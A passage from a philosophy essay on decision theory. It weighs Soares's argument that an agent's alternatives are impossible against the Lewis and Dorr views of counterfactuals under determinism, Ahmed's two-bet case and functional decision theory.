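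The situation is possible in itself, however, even though it is inconsistent with the rest of the story. A person could have a letter and no termites and refuse to pay. Her situation contradicts only the stipulation that the predictor is perfect and keeps to his rule. Soares himself says that the problem works just as well if the predictor is right 99% of the time, in which case her situation is merely rare.

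His general argument needs the same distinction. A chess program may consider thirty legal moves and play one. Someone who knew its code and the position could prove that it will not play the other twenty-nine. But every position it examines is an ordinary chess position, because the program models the board and not its own code. Soares is right that its alternatives are inconsistent with a full description of the world that includes the code. It does not follow that the program supposes anything impossible, because it does not suppose the full description.

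Philosophers have had a similar argument about deterministic laws. To suppose an act that the past and the laws jointly rule out, we have to give up one or the other. David Lewis keeps the past and allows a small violation of the actual laws shortly before the act. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Cian Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ all the way back, mostly in details too small to notice.

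The choice between them can affect what an agent should do. Arif Ahmed imagines two bets on the proposition that the past determined you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. An agent who follows causal decision theory and holds the past fixed prefers Bet 1, which does $9 better in either case. But if determinism is true, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Winning the $10 would require a breach of the laws of nature. In *Decision, Causality, and Predetermination* (2023), Boris Kment looks for a theory on which an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but choose Bet 2 here.

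This partly supports Soares. A causal agent can base her choice on an outcome that the actual laws rule out, and it is fair to ask whether she is considering the right outcomes. But the laws could have been different, so even the $10 prize occurs in some possible world. The debate about determinism is over which contingent fact the agent should suppose false.

A functional agent can give up a contingent fact too. "My function outputs two-boxing" conflicts with the combination of the truths of arithmetic, the definition of F, and the fact that she runs F. Only the last could have been otherwise. If she gives it up, she is making the supposition that Schwarz recommended, and the parallel with determinism holds. The parallel fails if she keeps it, because she then has to give up a necessary truth. Her main reason for keeping it would be to make her supposition change the output of every other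 instance of F as well, including one on the far side of the universe that has no connection with her.
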